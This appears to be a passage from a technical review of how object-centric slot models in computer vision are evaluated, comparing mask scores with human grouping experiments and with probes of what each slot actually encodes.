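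Venkatesh and colleagues built a test set, SpelkeBench, by taking 500 images with existing labels and removing the segments that didn't fit the definition. They dropped sky and ground, then removed by hand things that don't move in practice, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They also labelled 50 images from robot recordings themselves. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) uses the same set to test the discovery of movable objects. SpelkeBench is closer to a theory of human perception than COCO is, but its masks are still reference masks, based on a few researchers' judgments of what would move and not on anyone pushing the objects.

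Venkatesh and colleagues' model, SpelkeNet, learns from internet videos to predict motion. Given a photograph, it predicts what else would move if one point moved, repeats this for many simulated pushes, and groups the pixels that tend to move together in its predictions. They report that it matches the Spelke segments better than SAM does. A slot model trained on single photographs gets no direct evidence of what moves together, so it can match Spelke segments only to the extent that things that move together also have similar features.

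### Grouping by motion alone

People can use common motion to pick out an object even when nothing else marks it. In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) tested this with videos of random dots that move as the surfaces in an ordinary video moved. Each dot lasts only eight frames, so a single frame shows no object.

Tangemann and colleagues compared 40 motion-estimating neural networks with a 1998 model of how neurons in a motion area of the brain respond. This "motion energy" model filters the video for patterns that move in a given direction at a given speed. For each motion estimator, they trained the same kind of small network to mark the moving object in ordinary rendered videos, then tested it on the dots without further training.

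| Motion estimator | IoU on ordinary videos | IoU on random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy model | 75.9 | 60.0 |
| GMFlow, the best network on dots | 88.5 | 38.1 |
| FlowFormer++, the best network on ordinary videos | 90.8 | 9.2 |

They also asked people to identify shapes in such videos, to measure indirectly how well people segment them. Only the motion energy model did as well as the participants. So the network that best matched the labels on ordinary videos was among the least like people on the dot videos.

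None of these estimators is a slot model, so the result doesn't directly test slots. But it shows why a good match on familiar images is limited evidence of human-like grouping. A slot model that sees one frame at a time could not do this task, because the information is only in the change between frames.

### Slots at several levels of detail

Another way to handle the part and whole problem is to divide the image in several ways. *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs three Slot Attention modules side by side on features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. On COCO, two slots separate foreground from background, six divide the image by category, and eleven divide it into individual objects. An extra loss encourages consistency between slots at neighbouring levels, and labels for 10 per cent of the training images specify what each level should contain.

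The table gives ARI scores at the three levels, with and without the labels and the consistency loss.

| Model on COCO | Foreground | Categories | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, no labels | 27.5 | 40.6 | 36.7 |
| SPOT, 10% labels | 52.2 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| HSA, neither labels nor consistency loss | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| HSA, consistency loss only | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| HSA, labels only | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
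| HSA, both | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the labels. Without them, HSA is slightly behind SPOT on categories and individual objects, and the consistency loss adds less than a point at any level. So the hierarchy comes mostly from the annotators. Madan and colleagues accept this and argue that it is unavoidable, because categories are human constructs that appearance alone can't reveal. That seems right for the names and choice of categories, but it is too strong for the grouping itself, since SPOT tends to put several sheep in one slot without having seen a label.

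The three levels also leave out the case that makes the problem hard, since none has a slot for the mounted rider as a unit or for the horse's head. At the foreground level, the horse and rider share a slot with every other object in the picture, and at the other two levels they are separate.

Madan and colleagues show that scoring against fixed labels can penalize a reasonable division. In their examples, HSA separates ski poles from the skier and a plate from the food on it, and ARI counts both as errors because the COCO labels don't make these divisions. They argue that such a score can't distinguish a wrong division from a finer one that is equally valid. One would have to ask people to decide which it is.

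### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object or on different ones. They chose COCO photographs with one object at the centre and a second overlapping it. One dot was always at the centre of the image, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. They matched these distances between same-object and different-object pairs so that participants could not guess from distance alone.

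Each of the 255 photographs in the analysis appears in all four versions, which gives 1,020 trials. Each student saw a given photograph in only one version, so about 18 students contributed to each trial. The dots appeared on an empty screen one second before the photograph. Students had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and an eye tracker ended the trial if they looked away.

On average, participants' answers matched the COCO labels 90 per cent of the time, and no participant scored below 78 per cent. People were faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. They took longer when the object had an internal border between the dots, when the dots were on parts with different textures, or when the photograph contained several objects of the same kind. Internal borders and several objects of the same kind also cause slot models to split or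 merge objects.

Adeli and colleagues tested vision networks on the same trials by giving a small readout network the feature vectors of the patches under the two dots. They trained the readout on about 30,000 similar trials from other COCO images, taking the correct answers from the labels. The answer is "same" in half of the trials, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The last two columns concern reaction times.

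| Network | Training | Correct answers (%) | Correlation with reaction times | Divided by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| MAE transformer | Filling in hidden patches | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | Self-supervised | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet-1K labels | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
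| Supervised convolutional network | ImageNet-1K labels | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

The DINOv3 transformer and the supervised ones share an architecture, so the difference of about 21 points must come from their training methods and data. More data alone doesn't seem to explain it, because a transformer trained with supervision on the larger ImageNet-21K reached only 72.2 per cent. The original DINO, whose features DINOSAUR learns to reconstruct, is 15 points behind DINOv3, but its results are more relevant to the older slot models.

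The readout's 91.9 and the human 90 both measure agreement with the COCO labels, and the readout had 30,000 examples of those labels to learn from. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better than people.

### What the reaction times add

Reaction time can show how hard a trial was even when everybody answers it correctly. Adeli and colleagues therefore trained a second readout to predict the average reaction time for each trial from the same pair of feature vectors. They trained it on nine tenths of the trials, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every trial had been in a test set. The correlation in the table compares the predicted order of the trials, from fastest to slowest, with the order in the human data.

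Reaction times are noisy, so no model can predict them exactly. To estimate the noise, Adeli and colleagues randomly split the participants in half 20 times and correlated the two halves' average reaction times. The mean correlation was 0.42. They divided each model's correlation by 0.42, which gives DINOv3 a score of 0.83. They treat a score of 1.0 as agreement at the level of the human data.

That scale may make the models look closer to the ceiling than they are. Noise affects both sides when one half of the people is compared with the other, but only one side when a model's predictions are compared with human data. By the usual formula for unreliable measurements, a model that predicted the true average times exactly would correlate with those of one half at about $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.65. A correlation of 0.348 is a little over half of that limit. The order of the models stays the same,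 because all their correlations are divided by the same number.

DINOv3's predictions correlate with the human times within each of the four kinds of trial, at between 0.32 and 0.43, so the overall correlation doesn't come only from telling the kinds apart. However, each photograph supplies four trials with the same central dot, and Adeli and colleagues describe dividing the data by trial, not by photograph. If trials from one photograph were in both the training and the test set, the readout could have learned that people are generally slow on that photograph. Keeping each photograph's four trials in the same set would rule this out.

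The distance between the dots also affects how long people take to answer. Biswas, Vacher and colleagues (2026), in *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference*, explain response times by an expectation that nearby points belong together. On this account, people should answer "same" more slowly and "different" more quickly when the dots are farther apart. Adeli and colleagues found the first effect but little sign of the second. In either case, a model could predict part of the variation in response times from distance without representing any objects.

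Adeli and colleagues found better evidence that grouping matters by changing the features. They used DINOv3 to compute the similarity between every pair of patches in an image, then fine-tuned supervised networks to reproduce these similarities while still classifying ImageNet pictures. For the two supervised transformers, the normalised correlation with human times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Training the networks to copy DINOv3's summary of the whole image instead brought no improvement. So the similarities between patches, which Slot Attention also depends on, seem to explain the resemblance to human grouping.

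An earlier paper, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), comes a little closer to testing masks. Its model grows a region from the patch under the central dot by repeatedly adding connected patches whose features resemble those already in the region. With features from self-supervised transformers, it predicted reaction times better than versions with convolutional features did, although it had no training on the task or on object labels. The number of participants, their ages and the trials are the same in both papers, so they apparently use one dataset and neither is an independent replication of the other.

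### From patches to slots

Neither paper tested slots. The 2026 readout learned from labels how to combine two patch vectors, whereas a slot model has to divide the whole image among a few slots without labels. A slot model can put two sheep in one slot even when its features contain enough information to tell them apart.

The choice of photographs also removed much of the disagreement that a test of human grouping might look for. Adeli and colleagues inspected the images and excluded those where the intended object was ambiguous. They later dropped one more because a dot fell on a border between two objects. During the experiment, participants heard a tone when their answer differed from the label, so someone who at first treated a rider and horse as one object could have learned to separate them. The 90 per cent figure shows that people can apply COCO's division to clear cases, but not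 that they would choose it unprompted.

Two dots also test very little of a mask. A mask that covers a horse's body but misses all four legs passes every trial in which both dots are on the body. Since the experimenters placed both dots on labelled objects, the trials also don't show whether a mask spills into the background.

### Being right and being wrong in the same places

Even without these limits, equal accuracy wouldn't show that a model groups as people do, because the model and the people could fail on different images. Researchers can measure this with error consistency,

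$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Take a person who is right on 90 per cent of the two-dot trials and a readout that is right on 91.9 per cent. With unrelated errors, they would agree on 83.5 per cent. If every error of the readout fell on a trial that the person also got wrong, $\kappa$ would be about 0.88. If they never failed on the same trial, it would be about −0.10. The two accuracies are compatible with either, and Adeli and colleagues don't report this measure for the same-or-different answers.

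Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied it to 45 vision models, including commercial models that answer questions about images. Their tests cover two principles of Gestalt psychology, the study of how people see parts as wholes. To test one of these, closure, they asked the models to recognise 80 objects from filled silhouettes and compared the answers with those of ten people.

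Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four were as consistent with people as people are with each other. In 37 per cent of all pairs of models, the more accurate model was less consistent with people. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, so high accuracy and human-like errors can go together.

The other three tests concern grouping by similarity, such as picking the odd one out among coloured marks or photographs of objects. A model's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another (correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62). DINOv2 was the best of the image encoders on coloured marks but only average on objects. It is therefore risky to call a network's grouping "human-like" based on one experiment, including the two-dot experiment.

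Older results point the same way. In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, Biscione and Bowers (2022) tested 16 networks on patterns of dots and lines that people group strongly. Overall, the self-supervised networks and the vision transformers were less like people than the convolutional networks, the reverse of what Adeli and colleagues later found on photographs. The newer networks are better, but the stimuli also differ, and a network that groups the parts of a cat may not group three dots in a line.

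None of the 45 models in the battery is a slot model. A literature search found no study that scores slot masks against people's responses, though one may exist. Such a study could start without new participants, because Adeli and colleagues have released their data. A researcher could run a slot model on the 255 photographs and count two dots as "same" if the same slot has the highest weight at both. The slot weights at each patch add up to one, like the probabilities in Vacher and colleagues' maps, so the same formula would also give a graded answer to compare with the reaction times. For a fairer test of part and whole, the researcher could put back the ambiguous photographs, turn off the tone, and check whether the model gives intermediate answers where people are undecided.

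## Does a clean mask show that the slot holds that object and nothing else?

Even a mask that matched the way people divide a photograph would show only a region of the image, not what its slot contains.

Suppose a slot contains two numbers, 0.8 for the brightness of a cup and 0.3 for the brightness of the hand holding it. The decoder draws the cup from the first number and ignores the second. Its mask covers the cup exactly, and the slot's panel would look the same if the second number were 0.9. But a system that uses the slot itself as input also receives information about the hand.

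A slot can also contain less than its panel shows. The heart's outline in MONet's panels came from the attention network's mask, so the outline isn't evidence that the slot contains the heart's shape.

*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) tested GENESIS, which has separate codes for mask and appearance, on Multi-dSprites. It measured how much each code helped to predict the shapes' properties. Only the mask code provided information about position and orientation. A system that used only the appearance codes would therefore have no information about where anything was, even though every panel shows its object in the right place.

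### Reading an object's properties from its slot

The usual way to test what a slot contains is to freeze the model and train a small predictor to predict the object's colour, shape, size and position from the slot. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 200 slot models. They used four designs (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE) and five synthetic datasets, and trained ten models with different random seeds for each combination of design and dataset. They also trained 50 variational autoencoders, which describe the whole image with a single vector. For each model, the predictors were trained on 10,000 images and tested on 2,000 others.

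Models with a higher ARI also allowed better predictions, with a strong rank correlation for every property in every collection. Segmentation covering, which is based on overlap, had no consistent relation to prediction quality, whether weighted by size or not. Lower reconstruction error also correlated with better predictions, but generally less strongly than ARI did. Dittadi and colleagues add that in Papa, Winther and Dittadi's study of textured objects, ARI still correlated with prediction quality but reconstruction error no longer did.

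These results are good evidence that a model with better masks usually has more informative slots, at least for synthetic scenes. They are weaker evidence that each slot describes the object under its own mask. Slots have no fixed order, so in their main results Dittadi and colleagues pair slots with objects in whichever way makes the predictions most accurate. Suppose the slot that covers a red cube describes the blue sphere beside it, and the sphere's slot describes the cube. This method pairs each slot with the object it describes and counts both as correct.

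Pairing slots with objects by their masks would count both as wrong. Dittadi and colleagues also tried this pairing, and the correlation with ARI tended to be stronger.

Good predictions don't require separate objects either. The predictors recovered some properties, such as colour and size in CLEVR, from the single vector of an ordinary autoencoder, though usually less accurately than from slots.

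### Clean masks with poorer contents

Dittadi and colleagues then changed the test images in ways that did not appear in the training data. In some tests they altered a single object, for example by giving it the texture of the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, and in others the whole scene.

| Change to the test images | Effect on ARI | Effect on property prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One object has a new colour or shape | Usually none | Often much worse for that object, little change for the others |
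| One object has a new texture | Moderate drop in some cases | Often much worse for that object, little change for the others |
| A grey square hides part of the scene | Slight drop | Generally worse |
| The scene has more objects | Slight drop | Generally worse |
| The centre of the image is enlarged to fill the frame | Often a large drop | Generally worse |

The new colours are the most informative case. For recoloured objects, the predictors were tested only on properties other than colour and material, such as shape, size and position. A slot could therefore have a clean mask over a recoloured cube and still be a poor basis for predicting properties that the experimenters had not changed.

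Dittadi and colleagues retrained the predictors on the changed images to check whether they had failed only because the slots stored the same information in an unfamiliar form. Retraining brought no significant improvement when one object had changed, and only a slight improvement when the whole scene had changed. So the slots had probably lost information, or at least stored it in a form that was harder to extract.

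The stable predictions for the other objects suggest that changing one object doesn't spoil the neighbouring slots, but they don't show that those slots contain no information about the changed object. In the cup example, a predictor of the cup's brightness would use only the first number, so it would give the same answer whatever happened to the hand.

### Looking for the neighbours

To find out whether a slot contains anything else, an experimenter can try to predict the other objects from it. Brady and colleagues built this into a score when they tested their 2023 theorem on when each slot must match exactly one object. The slot identifiability score is

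$$\mathrm{SIS} = S_1 - S_2,$$

where $S_1$ measures how well a predictor recovers each object's properties from its best-matching slot, and $S_2$ how well it can do so when it has to use a different pairing of slots and objects. For numerical properties, both terms are the share of the variation that the predictor explains ($R^2$). For categories such as shape, they are the share of correct answers.

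If a cube's slot explains 0.95 of the variation in the cube's properties and 0.40 of the variation in a sphere's, the difference is 0.55. A slot with 0.60 for the cube and 0.05 for the sphere also gets 0.55. The first slot is informative but mixed, and the second is fairly pure but incomplete, so a paper should report both values.

On images, $S_2$ can be above zero even for perfect slots. The predictor may pair slots and objects differently in each image, and one of the wrong objects will often resemble the right one by chance. Brady and colleagues therefore calculate the same term for the true properties, $S_2^{\text{true}}$, and correct both parts:

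$$\mathrm{SIS} = \frac{S_1 - S_2^{\text{true}}}{1 - S_2^{\text{true}}} - \max\left(\frac{S_2 - S_2^{\text{true}}}{1 - S_2^{\text{true}}},\, 0\right).$$

With $S_2^{\text{true}} = 0.10$, the informative but mixed slot scores 0.94 − 0.33, or 0.61.

In the image models that Brady and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, the subtracted part was above zero throughout. This supports their suggestion that slots store information about several objects and the decoder ignores the extra information. Their predictor was a five-layer network, so some of this information may be hard for a simpler system to extract.

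The test works only if the objects' properties are unrelated. In artificial data with related objects, Brady and colleagues dropped the subtracted term, because it would have been above zero even for a perfect model. Photographs have the same problem, since from a slot that describes only a saddle you can guess that a horse is probably nearby.

### High ARI, mixed slots

Dang-Nhu measured the mixing in a different way. A set of decision trees (a random forest) learns to predict every object's properties from all the slots at once, and reports how important each number in each slot was. Adding these up gives the share $p_{jk}$ of slot $j$'s importance that concerns object $k$. For $V$ objects, the separation score of slot $j$ is

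$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{V} p_{jk}\log_V p_{jk}.$$

The score is 1 if the slot matters for only one object and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With five objects, a slot with 90 per cent of its importance on one object and 10 per cent on another scores 0.80, and a slot split evenly between two objects scores 0.57. Racah and Chandar had proposed a similar score, slot modularity, in *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020), but without a way to handle slots that change order between images.

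These are the results for Multi-dSprites, all out of 100. The error column shows how badly the trees predicted the properties, so lower is better. Two rows are for models trained on reconstruction alone, without the usual penalty on how much information the codes carry.

| Model | ARI | Separation in the slots | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet, masks from the attention network | 95 | 52 | 45 |
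| MONet, masks from the decoder | 80 | 75 | 26 |
| GENESIS | 85 | 90 | 24 |
| GENESIS, reconstruction only | 96 | 64 | 30 |
| IODINE | 80 | 70 | 37 |
| IODINE, reconstruction only | 75 | 35 | 61 |

The two versions of MONet are the clearest example of how a model can have better masks but worse slots. When the attention network supplies the masks, the ARI is 15 points higher than when the decoder does, but the slots are more mixed and less informative. Dang-Nhu attributes this to the decoder needing accurate shape information in the slot only when it has to draw the mask. The decoder's masks are therefore better evidence of what a MONet slot contains, even though they fit the objects less well.

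Removing the penalty raised the ARI of GENESIS by 11 points and lowered its separation by 26. Dang-Nhu describes the harm to separation as consistent, but removing the penalty improved both scores for the version of MONet with attention masks. Slot Attention trains without such a penalty. Dang-Nhu suspects that this harms its slots, but did not include Slot Attention in the experiments.

On CLEVR6, the standard versions of MONet and GENESIS had an ARI of 90 to 93 but a separation of only 46 to 50. With six objects, a slot whose importance was split evenly between two of them would score 61. (Dang-Nhu gives 57, which is the value for five objects.) By this measure, the slots were as mixed as if each one's importance were spread evenly over about two and a half objects. Some of this mixing may be noise, since random forests tend to assign a little importance even to irrelevant numbers.

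### Changing one object in the image

If a feature of the horse can be predicted from the saddle's slot, the slot may contain information about the horse, or the feature may just be something anyone could infer from the saddle. Changing the horse while leaving the saddle alone can separate these possibilities. If the saddle's slot also changes, it contains something about the horse. Both images need the same random starting slots, or the slots will differ because of the starting values.

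*Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) uses this idea for models without slots or masks. One object changes between two images, and a linear classifier has to identify it from the absolute change in the model's vector. Suppose that moving a cube changes the vector's two numbers by 0.1 and 0.9, and moving a sphere changes them by 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier can easily tell which object moved, although both numbers depend on both objects. A high score therefore shows that changes to different objects affect the vector differently, but not that each object has its own part of the vector.

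### Removing, editing and swapping slots

Another test is to change a slot and decode the result. Removing a slot should remove one whole object, editing it should change only that object, and moving it to another scene should add that object and nothing else. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues deleted objects this way in SlotDiffusion, parts of the objects remained until the overlapping slots were merged.

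How informative such a test is depends on the decoder. A spatial broadcast decoder draws each slot separately, so editing the cup's slot can change how much of the other slots' drawings is visible, but not the drawings themselves. If only the cup changes, that is mostly because of this design. The result is also little evidence about whether the slot holds information that the decoder ignores, such as the brightness of the hand in the first example.

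The test is harder for a transformer decoder, which can use every slot at every location. Brady et al. (2024) found that when such a model is trained without penalties, several slots often affect the same pixels. Editing one slot could therefore alter several objects.

In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) edited slots by simple arithmetic. They made pairs of images that differ in one property of one object, such as a cube that is red in one image and blue in the other. Subtracting the red cube's slot from the blue cube's slot gives a direction for "red to blue". They then added this direction to the slot of a red object in a different image and decoded the result. In the examples they show, the intended property changes predictably, with decoders that range from spatial broadcast to diffusion.

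To measure how far this works in general, they estimated each direction twice, using different objects in different images, and compared the two estimates by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Model and images | Same change | Different changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, CLEVR-Easy | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Slot Attention, CLEVR-Hard | 0.60 | 0.19 |
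| Slot model with diffusion decoder, CLEVR-Tex | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| CODA, MOVi-C | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A similarity of 0.66 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical. On the more realistic MOVi-C scenes, two estimates of the same change are no more similar than estimates of two different changes are on CLEVR-Easy. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low values to slots that split or merge objects.

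The comparison is weak evidence about whether a slot also contains information about neighbouring objects. The neighbours are the same in both images of a pair, so any information about them in the slot largely cancels out in the subtraction. The edits would be better evidence, as would the swaps in which Gandhi and colleagues exchange a property between two objects. But they present both as pictures and don't score how often other objects changed too.

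Such a score would be easy to calculate. If an edit to the cup's slot changes the image by 100 units of brightness in total, and 90 of them fall within the cup's reference mask, then 10 per cent of the change has leaked. An average over many random edits would be much more convincing than a few successful examples.

### Adding objects without using masks

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, turned the same arithmetic into a test of whole scenes. Image B is image A with, say, two blue cubes added, and image D is image C with the same cubes added in the same places. If a model represents objects separately, adding the cubes should change its vectors in the same way both times, so $z_B - z_A + z_C$ should be close to $z_D$. The score compares the error $L$ with the average error for a random image $\hat D$ in place of D:

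$$\mathrm{COAT} = 1 - \frac{L(z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D)}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}\left[L(z_A, z_B, z_C, z_{\hat D})\right]}.$$

The test doesn't need a decoder, masks or slots, so it also works on raw pixels. Pixel arithmetic scores 97.2 out of 100 when the objects don't overlap, but it fails where one object hides another. Say a floor pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, where a white cube covers it. In C, a grey sphere in front gives the same pixel a brightness of 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 in D because the sphere hides the cube. The arithmetic gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 for D, instead of 0.5. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 test cases with strong overlap, on which raw pixels score 75.5.

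A model could also do well by ignoring details such as colour, so each model first has to distinguish D from near misses, such as a version with one object missing or one property changed. Slot Attention and IODINE passed this test and then scored as follows, with standard errors over five runs.

| Representation | ARI | COAT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | none | 75.5 |
| IODINE | 92.2 | 47.5 ± 0.3 |
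| Slot Attention | 95.5 | 48.6 ± 14.1 |
| Slot Attention, duplicates replaced | 95.5 | 60.7 ± 15.6 |
| Slot Attention, duplicates and invisible slots replaced | 95.5 | 77.1 ± 0.7 |

Xie and colleagues traced Slot Attention's low score to two faults that the ARI doesn't measure. Often two slots contained the same object. Other slots were "invisible", with decoder masks that were zero everywhere but vectors that still had some content. The masks can look clean despite either fault, because the softmax can give all the pixels to the remaining slots.

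With both faults corrected, Slot Attention did slightly better than raw pixels. But finding the invisible slots required the decoder's masks, which a system that uses only the slots doesn't have.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because their standard errors are large. Slot Attention's uncorrected score is less than two standard errors below the pixel baseline, so some runs may have been much better than others. IODINE's score is clearly below the baseline, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to separate objects from the background.

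### Right answers from the wrong slot

Tests on photographs usually can't rely on a list of every object's true properties. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ask questions about the image instead. A small network translates the slots into the input format of a language model, which answers questions such as what colour an object is. The small network first learns this translation from about 558,000 examples, then trains together with the language model on another 665,000. The system is then tested on a range of question sets without further training.

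Question answering is meant to measure how useful the slots are, but a correct answer doesn't show which slot the information came from. If the slot for a table also contains the colour of a cup on it, the system can use the table's slot to answer a question about the cup correctly. A separate mask score wouldn't reveal this, because the cup's slot may still have an excellent mask. Property prediction with free pairing has the same weakness.

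Singh and colleagues therefore combine the two in one score, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA). For each question, they calculate how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the answer and select the $K$ most influential slots, where $K$ is the number of objects the question concerns. If the answer is right, the score is the IoU between the combined masks of the selected slots and the reference mask of those objects; otherwise it is 0.

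Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a cup, and the cup's slot has an IoU of 0.80 with the cup, while the table's slot has an IoU of 0.05 with it. Plain accuracy is 1. Grounded accuracy, an older measure, multiplies accuracy by the IoU of the model's mask for the cup, which gives 0.80. AwGA is also 0.80 if the cup's slot influenced the answer most, but 0.05 if the table's slot did.

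The questions come from the GQA collection, which supplies boxes around the relevant objects. Singh and colleagues turned the boxes into masks with a newer version of SAM. The table shows seven of their eight models, with Phi-2 as the language model. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with features from DINOv2.

| Model | Mask overlap (mIoU) | Right answers | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
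| mFRESA | 56.9 | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 |
| SlotDiffusion | 54.9 | 61.5 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| SPOT | 53.8 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 50.5 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 48.0 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 |
| StableLSD | 47.9 | 64.6 | 31.5 | 11.5 |

Of the eight models, FT-DINOSAUR has the best masks but ranks seventh in correct answers, while DINOSAURv2 ranks seventh in masks and second in correct answers. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the encoder on a fairly small collection such as COCO made FT-DINOSAUR's features less general. They conclude that mask scores are a weak guide to usefulness. They report a rank correlation of 0.35 for these eight models, but the printed scores give about −0.26; both correlations are weak. They also cite a rank correlation of −0.2 from another comparison, but it covers only four models and so provides hardly any evidence.

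The joint score, AwGA, changes the ranking by mask overlap much less than this would suggest. mFRESA and FT-DINOSAUR swap the top two places, and no other model moves by more than two places. The rank correlation between AwGA and mask overlap is about 0.88, compared with 0.17 between AwGA and right answers. So in this comparison, choosing a model by its masks would have worked nearly as well as choosing by AwGA. The best and worst models also differ by only 2.4 points of AwGA.

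The scores are low, which is more striking than their order. When mFRESA answers correctly, the average overlap (its score divided by its share of right answers) is 0.58 for grounded accuracy but only 0.21 for AwGA. The most influential slots are therefore often not on the object in question, which fits the other evidence of mixed slots.

But part of the drop may come from the measurement. Sensitivity to a small change is an imperfect sign of which slot supplied the answer, and another common attribution method lowers mFRESA's score from 13.9 to 9.5. The language model can also guess, and when it does, the most influential slot is poor evidence of what the slots hold. With random noise in place of the image, it still answered 38 per cent of the ordinary GQA questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for mFRESA.

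The baseline, mFRESA, simply extends StableLSD, which reconstructs pixels with a diffusion model. Singh and colleagues added a decoder for DINOv2 features and one for edge directions. Mask overlap rose from 47.9 to 56.9, AwGA from 11.5 to 13.9, and accuracy on GQA from 51.5 to 53.9. In this case, the same change improved the masks and made the slots more useful.

### Masks as a first check

Mask scores are calculated from just the masks and the reference outlines, so they take much less compute than the language-model test, which required up to 28 hours of training on eight large processors for the slowest models. Dittadi and colleagues recommend ARI for choosing between models when reference masks are available, and their correlations support this for synthetic scenes.

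Dang-Nhu's results can be reconciled with those of Dittadi and colleagues, even though ARI and separation ranked Dang-Nhu's trained models on Multi-dSprites very differently. Dang-Nhu notes that both scores start low and rise during training, so a set of models that includes failed runs will show a strong relation between them. That relation can vanish among models that all have good masks. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Dittadi and colleagues test whether an object's properties are in a slot, while Dang-Nhu tests whether the slot is free of other objects.

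Someone with ten training runs of one model can reasonably discard those with poor masks before testing any slots. To choose among the rest, they need to test what the slots contain, preferably by using the masks to match each slot to an object and then checking whether the slot also predicts neighbouring objects. If the slots will be used on unfamiliar images, the test should include some.
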